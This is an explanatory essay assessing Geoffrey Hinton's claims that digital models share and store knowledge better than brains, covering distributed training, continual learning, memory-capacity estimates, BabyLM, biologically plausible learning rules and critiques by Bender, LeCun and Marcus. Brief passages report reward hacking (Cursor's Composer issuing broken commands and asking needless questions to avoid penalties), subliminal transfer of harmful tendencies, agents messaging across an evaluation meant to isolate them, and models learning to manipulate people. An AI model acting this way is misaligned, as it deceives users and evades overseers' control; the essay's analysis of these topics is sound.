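A small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in computation. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in computing, calculates from these results in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one site to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and better methods may reduce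 the extra computation needed. In *SPICE* (2026), for instance, copies exchange fewer numbers with more partners, which limits the loss of quality as copies are added.

Adding copies also brings diminishing returns, as the theory of critical batch size predicts. In the 2023 experiments, 16 copies reached a perplexity of 14.91, while 64 copies reached 14.96 despite processing four times as much data in the same number of steps.

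Frontier companies have less need for long-distance pooling because they can house their chips together. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models overall. Frontier companies could need long-distance pooling more if no single site can supply enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build much larger single sites first.

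### Frozen weights

A model's weights normally stop changing once it is deployed. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her team's Tuesday meeting has moved to Thursday. The copy that answers her can use this for the rest of the conversation because her message is in its *context*, the text it processes each time it produces a reply. If the product has a memory feature, the software may save a note and insert it into her later conversations. Neither process changes the weights, so if a colleague asks another copy about the meeting, that copy has no information about the move.

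A physicist makes this the main point of a critique of Hinton, published in March 2026 as part of his series in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. He argues that Hinton's wording leads the public to picture chatbots that learn in real time and instantly update one another. Current language models do most of their learning before release, he writes, and seem to learn from a conversation only because the software stores it and refers back to it. He concedes that he may be exaggerating what Hinton meant, and says he would have no complaint if Hinton were speaking only to experts.

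He is right about deployed models, and they work this way partly because learning takes extra computation. According to Epoch AI, the backward pass that computes a gradient takes twice as much computation as the forward pass that processes the text. A chatbot that also learned from everything it read would therefore need about three times as much computation as one that only read it.

His objection about conflicting updates is weaker. He asks what happens if training on one server's data would lower a weight and training on another's would raise it. Such conflicts occur constantly in ordinary training, and averaging resolves them, as it did for the copies that trained on seagulls and ostriches.

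In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues tested a hard case. They sorted the training text into clusters of similar documents and gave each copy of the model a different cluster, so the copies' updates were likely to conflict. These copies learned more slowly at first than copies trained on shuffled text, but finished at almost the same perplexity (15.02, against 15.08 for shuffled text). The model was small, and the result may not hold for every kind of data, but it shows that conflicting updates need not prevent copies from pooling what they learn.

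Averaging updates works poorly for facts that are true for one user and false for another. If half the users say their manager is called Kim and the other half say Lee, averaging makes both names more likely for everybody. To give each user the right name, the model would have to learn which name goes with which person, and it might then reveal that private information to strangers. Keeping a note in each user's memory file avoids both problems.

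OhmyNews also disputes Hinton's statement that the copies do "exactly the same thing". Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum, and large parallel computations often give slightly different results on different hardware. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting first gives 1. A model computes vast numbers of such sums, and small differences can occasionally change which word it outputs.

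This is a fair correction of Hinton's wording, but it doesn't undermine pooling, which requires only that each weight has the same role in every copy. The copies in Decoupled DiLoCo regularly overwrite their weights with the merged ones, which removes any differences that have built up. After 24 steps on different data, the copies differ far more because of learning than because of rounding.

### New weights every five hours

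Some products shorten the wait between versions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, reports that it can produce a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, every five hours. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. Its software records how programmers respond to Composer and converts the responses into rewards. Training on these rewards makes well-received behavior more likely, and the company then sends the new weights to users.

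According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and follow-up messages showing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 percent. These are the company's own figures, but they are evidence against the physicist's conclusion that learning from so many users and sharing the results is practically impossible. He based that conclusion partly on a chatbot's estimate of the computation required, and he assumed that learning would have to be immediate. A company that collects the data first and trains on it a few hours later needs much less computation.

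Cursor's method is still far from 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. A copy doesn't learn between checkpoints. If one programmer shows it an unusual fix, the other copies learn it only if the fix produces a reward strong enough to stand out among the rewards from everyone else's interactions. The method is good at adjusting habits that many interactions reward or punish, such as how often the model makes unrequested code edits, but much less suited to passing on one person's discovery.

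Copying a checkpoint can also pass on bad habits. Composer learned to issue broken commands because this let it avoid negative rewards, and it put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. Every copy of a checkpoint has the same habits, whereas a person's habits spread only if other people imitate them.

Developers therefore have to check what they pool. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator program tested whether each participant's update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with that on other data, to catch participants who copied others' work. In an average round, 24 participants submitted updates and the system used 17 of them. Conversations with the public would need at least as much checking, since they contain jokes, mistakes and deliberate attempts to mislead the model.

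### Learning without forgetting

In *continual learning*, a model keeps acquiring knowledge in its weights after its main training without losing what it already knows. This is difficult because the same weights hold many different things, so training on new material overwrites some of the old. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could answer before. When they trained all the weights in the ordinary way, its score on those questions fell by 89 percent.

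The researchers then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only those used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11 percent. That is a big improvement, but a model that lost 11 percent with every batch of new facts would soon be of little use. The experiment also used a small model and only one kind of knowledge.

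Developers who retrain a model centrally can also mix in old material to limit forgetting. Lidin and colleagues used repeated ordinary web text for about a quarter of the data in their last stage of pretraining, and 20 percent in part of their later training. This works well when one team controls the schedule and still has the old data. It is harder for a copy that is supposed to learn during a conversation, because every small lesson would need old text mixed in with it.

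Another option is *model merging*, in which developers train copies on different subjects and average their weights once at the end. It resembles Hinton's example of a thousand students who take different courses and share their weights. Douillard and colleagues review work in which merging succeeded, notably when the models started from the same pretrained weights. Researchers have also developed ways to resolve conflicts between the models. But the copies have drifted furthest apart by the time they are merged. The 2023 DiLoCo paper describes merging as the extreme case of its own method, with only one exchange, and as inferior to repeated averaging, so Hinton's students would do better to share their weights throughout the year.

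### Text, hidden signals and caches

Models can also learn from one another's outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written solutions from its large reasoning model. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error instead solved 47 percent. The smaller models saw only the words of the solutions, so this was distillation in the slow form that Hinton compares to human education, but it still worked better than trial and error.

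A teacher model can pass a trait to a pupil model through outputs that seem unrelated to that trait, if both start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) call this *subliminal learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and pupil came from different base models.

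The mathematics shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight for some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the pupil's by about Jd. When the pupil takes a small step to close this gap, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this brings it closer to the teacher, compare that direction with d:

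d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the pupil moves toward the teacher or, at worst, gets neither closer nor farther away, whatever the input is about. Training on lists of numbers can therefore shift the weights that affect opinions about owls. A model with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't hold for it.

Subliminal learning lies somewhere between pooling and ordinary teaching. The student model has no access to the teacher's weights, but it learns from the teacher's outputs only because its own weights correspond to the teacher's. The experiments transferred preferences and general tendencies, but they did not show that lists of numbers could convey a large body of facts. A company that wants two copies to have the same knowledge can copy the weights.

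Models can also exchange their internal states. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache to avoid recomputing them. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that another model could use. The second model answered questions a few percent more accurately than when the two communicated in text, and about twice as fast. Identical copies of a model can share a cache without translation, so one copy can read a long manual and the others can load its cache and answer questions about the manual without reading it. Of all the ways to share what a copy has just read, this is the closest to Hinton's description, but the knowledge lasts only as long as the software keeps the cache.

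The simplest way for AI systems to share knowledge is to send each other messages. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. A message enters the recipient's context without changing its weights, so the agents could coordinate on this scale without continual learning.

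For a single fact, a message is better than a change of weights. Every copy that reads a line of text giving a server's address can use the address within seconds, without risk of forgetting. Messages are much worse at conveying skills. A model that plays chess badly won't play well after reading a page of advice, just as a person wouldn't, and a library of advice may not fit in its context.

### Which version of the claim holds

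Copies of a model can pool what they learn during training, and the DiLoCo experiments show that they can do it over modest network connections with little loss of quality, at least with up to about 20 copies. Every deployed copy also receives whatever the developers put into the next set of weights. This is enough to support Hinton's claim that a chatbot has learned far more than any one person could, because most of that learning takes place before release.

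The claim that all copies know whatever one copy learns depends on continual learning. Copies would have to turn individual experiences into lasting weight changes, keep their old knowledge, and reject false or private information before the changes spread. Cursor has reduced the delay in sharing to hours for habits that many users reward, and shared notes and caches can spread a particular fact almost at once. No system described here meets all three requirements for skills and knowledge in general. Until one does, most of what each of a thousand deployed copies experiences in a year of work will reach the others only if someone writes it down or trains a new version on it.

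## Comparisons of brains and neural networks as learners

Pooling knowledge helps only a learner that has copies. Hinton also claims that even a single network has a better method than the brain for putting knowledge into its connections, because chatbots know far more than people with only about a hundredth as many connections. Researchers have quantified both sides of this comparison, but the figures for the brain are much rougher.

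### What a trillion weights can store

To measure how much a network has stored, an experimenter has to know exactly how much information its training data contain. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) therefore wrote English biographies of fictional people. Each person has a name, a date of birth and five other attributes, such as a university and an employer, nearly all chosen at random. A city of birth picked from 200 contains log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, a date picked from 67,200 contains 16 bits, and a whole biography contains about 50. The researchers trained networks on biographies of as many as 20 million people, then used the networks' accuracy to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits they had stored.

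Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight. The networks could also answer questions about the facts, so they had done more than memorize sentences. At this rate 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

Ordinary training probably stores less than this. The networks reached 2 bits per weight only after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and stored half as much after 100. When useless text also outnumbered useful text by seven to one, they stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge, or half as much if the useful text was labeled.

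In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random strings instead of biographies. Random strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so the networks did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

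These constants depend on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the literature as 2 to 4 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in another family of small networks. Morris and colleagues list capacities only for networks with fewer than 7 million weights, so the claim that a trillion weights can hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits is a long extrapolation.

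Morris and colleagues also found that a network memorizes until it is full and then begins to generalize, replacing details of particular examples with patterns that many examples share. They mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the training text. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model has to rely on patterns. This supports Hinton's account that large models must fit a great many examples into comparatively few connections.

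### What people remember

Brain cells connect at synapses, which grow or shrink with experience. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely a synapse can hold its size. They looked in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, for places where one cell makes two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses have received the same signals, so they should be the same size, and any difference measures the brain's imprecision.

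In 17 such pairs, the two sizes were nearly identical. The largest of all the synapses was about 60 times the size of the smallest. That range has room for about 26 sizes that differ by more than the imprecision, so each synapse could store log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A hundred trillion synapses could then hold 470 trillion bits, over a hundred times as much as a trillion weights.

But nobody can recall 470 trillion bits. As *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out, counting a synapse's states gives the information available to an ideal observer who can inspect it directly. A brain has to store and retrieve memories through the firing of cells, and may need many synapses to do this reliably. Similarly, a 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values but stores only 2 to 3.6 bits.

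Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, measured memory through behavior instead. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by study time. The result was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime.

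Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits, and 20 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies also contain about that much. A network with half a billion weights, small by current standards, could store the same amount.

| | Model with a trillion weights | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1 trillion | About 100 trillion |
| Distinguishable states, per connection | 16 bits | About 4.7 bits |
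| Knowledge, total | At most 2 to 3.6 trillion bits | About 1 billion bits |
| Knowledge, per connection | At most 2 to 3.6 bits | About 0.00001 bits |

On these figures, the model can hold 2,000 to 3,600 times as much as a person, which is consistent with Hinton's statement that chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person. Merkle says Landauer's estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the true ratio could be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands. Even a ratio in the hundreds would support Hinton's claim that chatbots know far more than a person.

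It's much less clear that the figures show a better way of getting knowledge into connections. Landauer counted what people could recognize or recall in tests. Merkle notes that this count leaves out what someone learns in order to ride a bicycle. It also leaves out much of what people need to recognize a friend from behind or cross an icy street. A large share of the brain's synapses presumably serve skills like these, but the model's total has to cover everything it has learned. Landauer made the same distinction in the title of his reply to researchers who criticized the estimate, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

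Spare connections may also be useful. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has so much more hardware than storage requires. If he was right, a network that packs its facts tightly can store more of them but use them less flexibly. Nobody has tested this by comparing people and models, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the lowest row of the table as a score.

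### Learning from as much text as a child hears

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words while growing up. Developers train large models on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as much. The brain therefore appears to be far better at learning from limited data.

A child becomes competent in a language after far fewer words than a language model does, but rough estimates suggest that the child doesn't store more information per word. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. Of these, 12 million encode the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, and only about 700 encode the rules of syntax. Spread over 100 million words of input, the total is about 0.125 bits per word. A trillion-weight model trained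 on 10 trillion tokens has room for 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token.

The multiple of 100,000 also exaggerates the gap, because most of the model's text teaches it things no child knows, such as case law and organic chemistry. A fairer comparison gives a network as much text as a child gets and tests it on what children learn, as the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, has done since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the 2026 edition, which has one track for models trained on fewer than 100 million words and another for fewer than 10 million. Participants may train a model on the same text up to ten times, so *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) counts the words presented during training separately from the words in the corpus.

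Small models do fairly well on grammar. BLiMP, a standard English test, measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs in one respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". Guessing scores 50 percent, and when Alex Warstadt and colleagues introduced the test in 2020, individual people agreed with the expected answers 88.6 percent of the time. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the leaderboard of the 2026 multilingual track was 80.75 percent in May. Its own model, trained only on French, scored 85.97 percent on a similar test in Quebec French, but the two scores don't show which model is better because the tests and languages differ.

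A study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* tested language models on pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models trained on up to 100 million tokens did better than those trained on up to 10 million, but worse than both children and large models.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Qwenfant* (2026), an entry in this year's multilingual track, scored 11 points above its baseline, mostly because a large language model had summarized and translated the training text. But the large model was trained on far more text than any child hears, so its summaries and translations may have passed on some of what it had learned. Speech addressed to children doesn't seem to be what models lack, since the paper cites earlier participants who found that some of it made models worse on standard tests.

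Changes to the network's design have helped more than changes to the order of its training text. Based on the 2023 competition, Wilcox (2025) recommends the LTG-BERT architecture as a starting point for small language models. In 2025, the most effective entries again changed the architecture or the training objective, while many others tried ordering the text from easy to hard. If engineers can still gain this much by redesigning the network, part of the gap with children comes from current designs and may not be permanent.

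Children also see, touch and ask questions, and they start with brains shaped by evolution, so even BabyLM doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. Still, the results fit Hinton's remark that brains and models solve somewhat different problems, since the brain learns more from a small amount of data.

### The undergraduate and the pretrained model

On an MIT panel that CBMM recorded, Hinton replied by comparing an educated student with a pretrained model instead of an untrained one. The student learns quickly because of her rich *prior*, everything she already believes about how the world is likely to work, and Hinton saw no reason why a digital system could not have a similar one.

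A good test of this would give a person and a pretrained model the same material on a subject new to both. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues ran one in 2023, using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave language models and a person the same grammar book, word list and example sentences. When translating from English into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 and the person scored 57.0 on a scale that measures overlap with reference translations. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model translated in that direction about as well as the person.

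The comparison covers one language and one human learner. The model also worked from the book in its context and would retain no Kalamang in its next conversation. Still, this is the comparison Hinton asked for, and the model did about as well as the person.

A weakness of the reply is that a model needs trillions of tokens to build its prior, while a student needs only a tiny fraction of that. This inefficiency matters less than it might seem for Hinton's larger argument, because developers build the prior once and every copy has it, whereas each student has to start from the beginning.

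People now disagree about how far the prior reaches. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who sat on the same panel and later founded the company Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, but has a worse career than a student who practices for 100 hours and does well. On this view, a model can succeed on a test because its developers trained it on a lot of similar material, and may still fail at work that a person with the same score would find easy.

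Hinton's latest view is more optimistic. In June, according to Fortune (2026), he argued that a model could reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. The contradiction would show that something needs to change, and the model could train on it without new data. He concluded that models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data", and said that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, agrees.

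This should work best in mathematics, where a proof can settle which belief is wrong. Elsewhere, finding a contradiction often isn't enough to show which belief to give up. Suppose a model believes that a shop closes at six on weekdays and also that a customer bought milk there at seven on a Tuesday. It can infer that one belief is false or that the shop made an exception, but someone has to ask the shopkeeper to find out which. Reasoning can help a model make better use of its data, and so narrow the gap Sutskever describes, but it can't replace every observation the model lacks.

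### Huszár's two objections

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, criticized Hinton's argument in a May 2023 blog post, *Mortal Komputation*. He argued that pooling what copies learn helps only if each copy learns enough from each interaction, and that researchers' failure to find a brain-like learning rule as good as backpropagation does not show that none exists.

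He illustrates the objection to pooling with word order. To use invented numbers, suppose a network needs 10,000 sentences to learn that a certain language puts the verb last, and a person needs 100. If 10,000 copies of the network read one sentence each and pool their updates, they can all learn the rule, but one attentive person would have learned it from 100 sentences. If a person learns 100 times as much from each interaction as a copy does, it takes more than 100 copies to outdo her. Once the copies have learned the rule, they learn almost nothing from another million sentences with the verb at the end.

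Pretraining shows that using many copies of a model can make up for inefficient learning when data is plentiful. Developers can process more text in months than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, so it doesn't matter much that the model learns little from each page. The objection is stronger where data is scarce. If doctors have recorded only three cases of a rare disease, a thousand copies have the same three cases to study as one copy. They can learn as much about the disease as a good doctor only if a single copy can learn as much from three cases as she can.

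Most conversations between the copies and users resemble earlier ones, and the few that contain something new may contain it only once. Hinton's comparison with the educated adult partly answers Huszár, since a pretrained model can learn a lot from a single document in its context. But copies can't pool that learning unless it also ends up in their weights.

Huszár also objects to how Hinton reached his view of the brain. Hinton spent decades looking for a learning procedure that the brain could use and that worked as well as backpropagation. He never found one, and came to suspect that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does. The failure is some evidence for this, but its strength depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched and whether they tested their candidates on the kind of learning brains are good at.

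### Learning rules a brain could use

Backpropagation as engineers use it would not work in a brain, for two main reasons. The error has to travel backward through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, and no known mechanism would keep two separate sets of synapses matched. The error signals also have to pass through the network without disturbing the activity of its cells, which is unlike any feedback neuroscientists have observed.

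Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested two kinds of substitute for backpropagation. *Feedback alignment* sends the error back through fixed random connections, which don't have to match the forward ones. *Target propagation* trains a second set of connections to run the network in reverse. Instead of an error, these connections give each layer an estimate of what its activity should have been for the network to give the right answer. The layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activity closer to that target.

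Some versions came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers then tried ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 28.6 percent of the test pictures correctly with backpropagation, 6.9 percent with feedback alignment, and 1.7 percent with the best version of target propagation. Guessing would give 0.1 percent. All the scores are low partly because the networks did not use weight sharing, a standard technique that a brain could not use.

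This is the best evidence here for Hinton's suspicion, and he co-wrote the paper. But the paper is more cautious than his later argument. It says it is premature to conclude that target propagation cannot do well on ImageNet, and suggests that the methods may need better tuning, that researchers may need to find new ones, or that other adaptive abilities may help people with such tasks. The experiment also compared backpropagation, which engineers had refined for years, with a few guesses at what the brain might be doing, so it did not test the brain's own learning rule.

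*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), by Yuhang Song and colleagues, describes a more recent candidate, *prospective configuration*, which does better than backpropagation at some tasks. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and this changes the network's activity. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

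Song and colleagues use the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If the bear's ear is injured, the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing. It should then stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

Each rule can be illustrated with a small network in which the river activates one hidden unit, that unit produces both expectations, and all three connections start at a strength of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers both the river's connection to the hidden unit and the hidden unit's connection to the sound to 0.9. The expected sound falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.9, because it depends on the same connection from the river.

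With prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity first settles at two-thirds, the value that minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches with the river, the silence and the smell. At that activity the network would predict too little smell, so the connection to the smell rises to 1.022. The connection from the river falls to 0.967 and the connection to the sound falls to 0.956. The expected sound is now 0.924 and the expected smell 0.988. The expected sound has changed less in this one step than under backpropagation, but for the same amount of correction to the sound, the expected smell falls only about three-tenths as much.

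In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks that learned this way did better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time or the task kept changing, as is usual for an animal. These networks were far smaller than language models, and on a digital computer the settling takes many steps of calculation for each example. The result supports Huszár but does not refute Hinton, because the brain may use a rule that is better than backpropagation at an animal's kind of learning but worse at fitting trillions of shuffled examples into a trillion weights.

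Experiments on physical hardware are relevant to the same question, because Hinton wants a learning rule for analog machines that exploits their quirks without a good model of them. Logan Wright and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks made of optical, mechanical and electronic components could learn to classify sounds and images. The signal passed forward through the real device, but a computer calculated the gradient using a digital model of the device, which had to be fairly accurate. In 2023 Ali Momeni and colleagues removed that requirement by training acoustic, optical and microwave systems without a backward pass, using a local rule related to Hinton's forward-forward algorithm.

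These systems solved only small problems, such as telling vowels apart. In a 2025 review, *Training of physical neural networks*, Momeni and colleagues concluded that no method for such hardware had yet matched the scale and performance of backpropagation in ordinary deep learning. Researchers have found rules that work without a model of the hardware, as Hinton hoped, but not one that could train anything like a chatbot. Until they do, he can fairly say that backpropagation is the best learning rule anyone knows how to use at scale. It remains a conjecture that backpropagation is better than the brain's rule.

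### Energy

The brain's clearest advantage is its low energy use, which set off Hinton's change of mind. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling, or about as much as 6,000 brains use in their first 20 years.

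Copying also changes this comparison, because each new person's brain uses another 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, while a new copy of the model needs no further training. If the model's copies did the work of more than 6,000 people, training it would have used less energy than those people's brains did in that time, although the copies would still need power to run.

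## Tests of what models learn from text about the world and about people

A chatbot learns mostly from text, while children also learn from objects and people. Hinton's critics have long argued that text can teach a model little more than which words tend to go together. If they are right, the model will struggle to surpass people at most intellectual work and may not know enough about people to deceive them. Some of the critics' arguments can now be compared with experimental results.

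### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus replies that it's a great idea, because B used to give replies like that. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

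Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. Nothing the octopus receives connects the word "stick" to sticks. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They also gave A's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped her.

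The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people. If it had also read survival manuals and thousands of reports of bear attacks, it could probably have advised A well, as current chatbots can. Bender and Koller could reply that giving good advice doesn't show understanding, but their argument would then no longer give a reason to expect the system to fail at any task, and Hinton's argument depends on what systems can do.

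Current models also learn from more than the form of language. Developers train them on pictures and on programs that either run or crash. On the panel recorded by CBMM, Hassabis pointed out that human feedback also provides some contact with the world, because the people who give it live in the world. If a rater marks down a recipe because she cooked it and it was inedible, her rating gives the model information about food that the recipe did not contain.

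### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's objection is about the amount and kind of data that language models learn from. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compares a model's training text with what a child has seen by the age of four. He estimates that the text contains about 2 × 10¹³ bytes (10¹³ tokens of two bytes each), while the child's optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes, at 20 million bytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. In a passage quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

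He has since changed both figures. His estimate of the text is now five times as large. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports a version in which each eye has about a million nerve fibers, each carrying about one byte a second. The two eyes together then carry about two million bytes a second, a tenth of the earlier rate.

| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
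| A child's vision by age four | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Vision compared with text | 50 times as much | About the same |

The child therefore no longer leads in the amount of data, and the argument now depends on what the data contain. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains LeCun's view with the example of a dropped bottle. The person who drops it knows that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but no system can do that for every possible next frame of a video. A system that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun wants systems to learn an abstract description of the scene and predict only that.

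Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner gets from vision, because each moment looks much like the one before. A reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that such comparisons should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the pictures that developers use to train models. A child born blind receives none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes and still learns what words mean and what people want. Her case is stronger evidence against the importance of visual data than against LeCun's broader claim about experience, because she still touches things and acts on them.

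*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) defines the missing ability as a *world model*, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A system with a world model can plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal state. A manipulator needs such a model of people, one that predicts, for example, how a remark will change what a widower believes and feels.

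Text is a much better source of information about how people react to each other than about how physical objects behave. Writers seldom describe how water splashes, because their readers already know. But novels, court records and online arguments contain millions of cases in which someone says something and someone else reacts, and they often explain why. A transcript omits the speakers' faces and tones of voice but keeps their words. LeCun's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a model can learn from text to control a household robot well than to doubt that it can learn to lie well.

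Perona's objection on the CBMM panel, that AI systems were "poisoned by correlations", applies to both. Correlations are enough to predict what will happen, but anyone who wants to change the world has to know what causes what, and that requires experiments. Suppose fundraising letters that name a particular child bring in more money. The name may move people to give, or the charities that use names may have richer donors. A model that has read every letter can predict the donations either way. To find out whether adding a name would help, someone has to choose at random which donors get a letter with a name.

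However, a model can read about the many experiments that psychologists and advertisers have published on what persuades people. Developers can also run new ones. Cursor already tests which behavior people respond well to by turning users' reactions into rewards for retraining its model. Perona's point therefore limits what a model can learn from text alone, but not what a deployed system can learn with its developer's help.

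### Hinton against Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks language models imitate understanding. In a May 2026 post, reproduced in traeai's *Geoffrey Hinton's Response to Gary Marcus* (2026), Hinton quoted Marcus's description of such a model: "It gloms on to different clusters of text. That is all."

Marcus's fuller account, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, is that a model breaks its training text into many small pieces and recombines them. Sometimes it reproduces whole passages, as the *New York Times* showed in its lawsuit against OpenAI. At other times it combines pieces that don't belong together. ChatGPT once said that Marcus had a pet chicken named Henrietta, and he suspects it had mixed him up with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. In *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs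 really work*, Marcus discusses another system that repeated a Reddit joke about putting glue on pizza as if it were advice.

These mistakes come from systems that are now years old, and people also make mistakes about things they understand. The dispute over how prediction works is more important. Hinton told CBS in 2023 that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences." Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, replied that this was false, because a program with a big enough database could find the most similar sentence on record and copy what came next.

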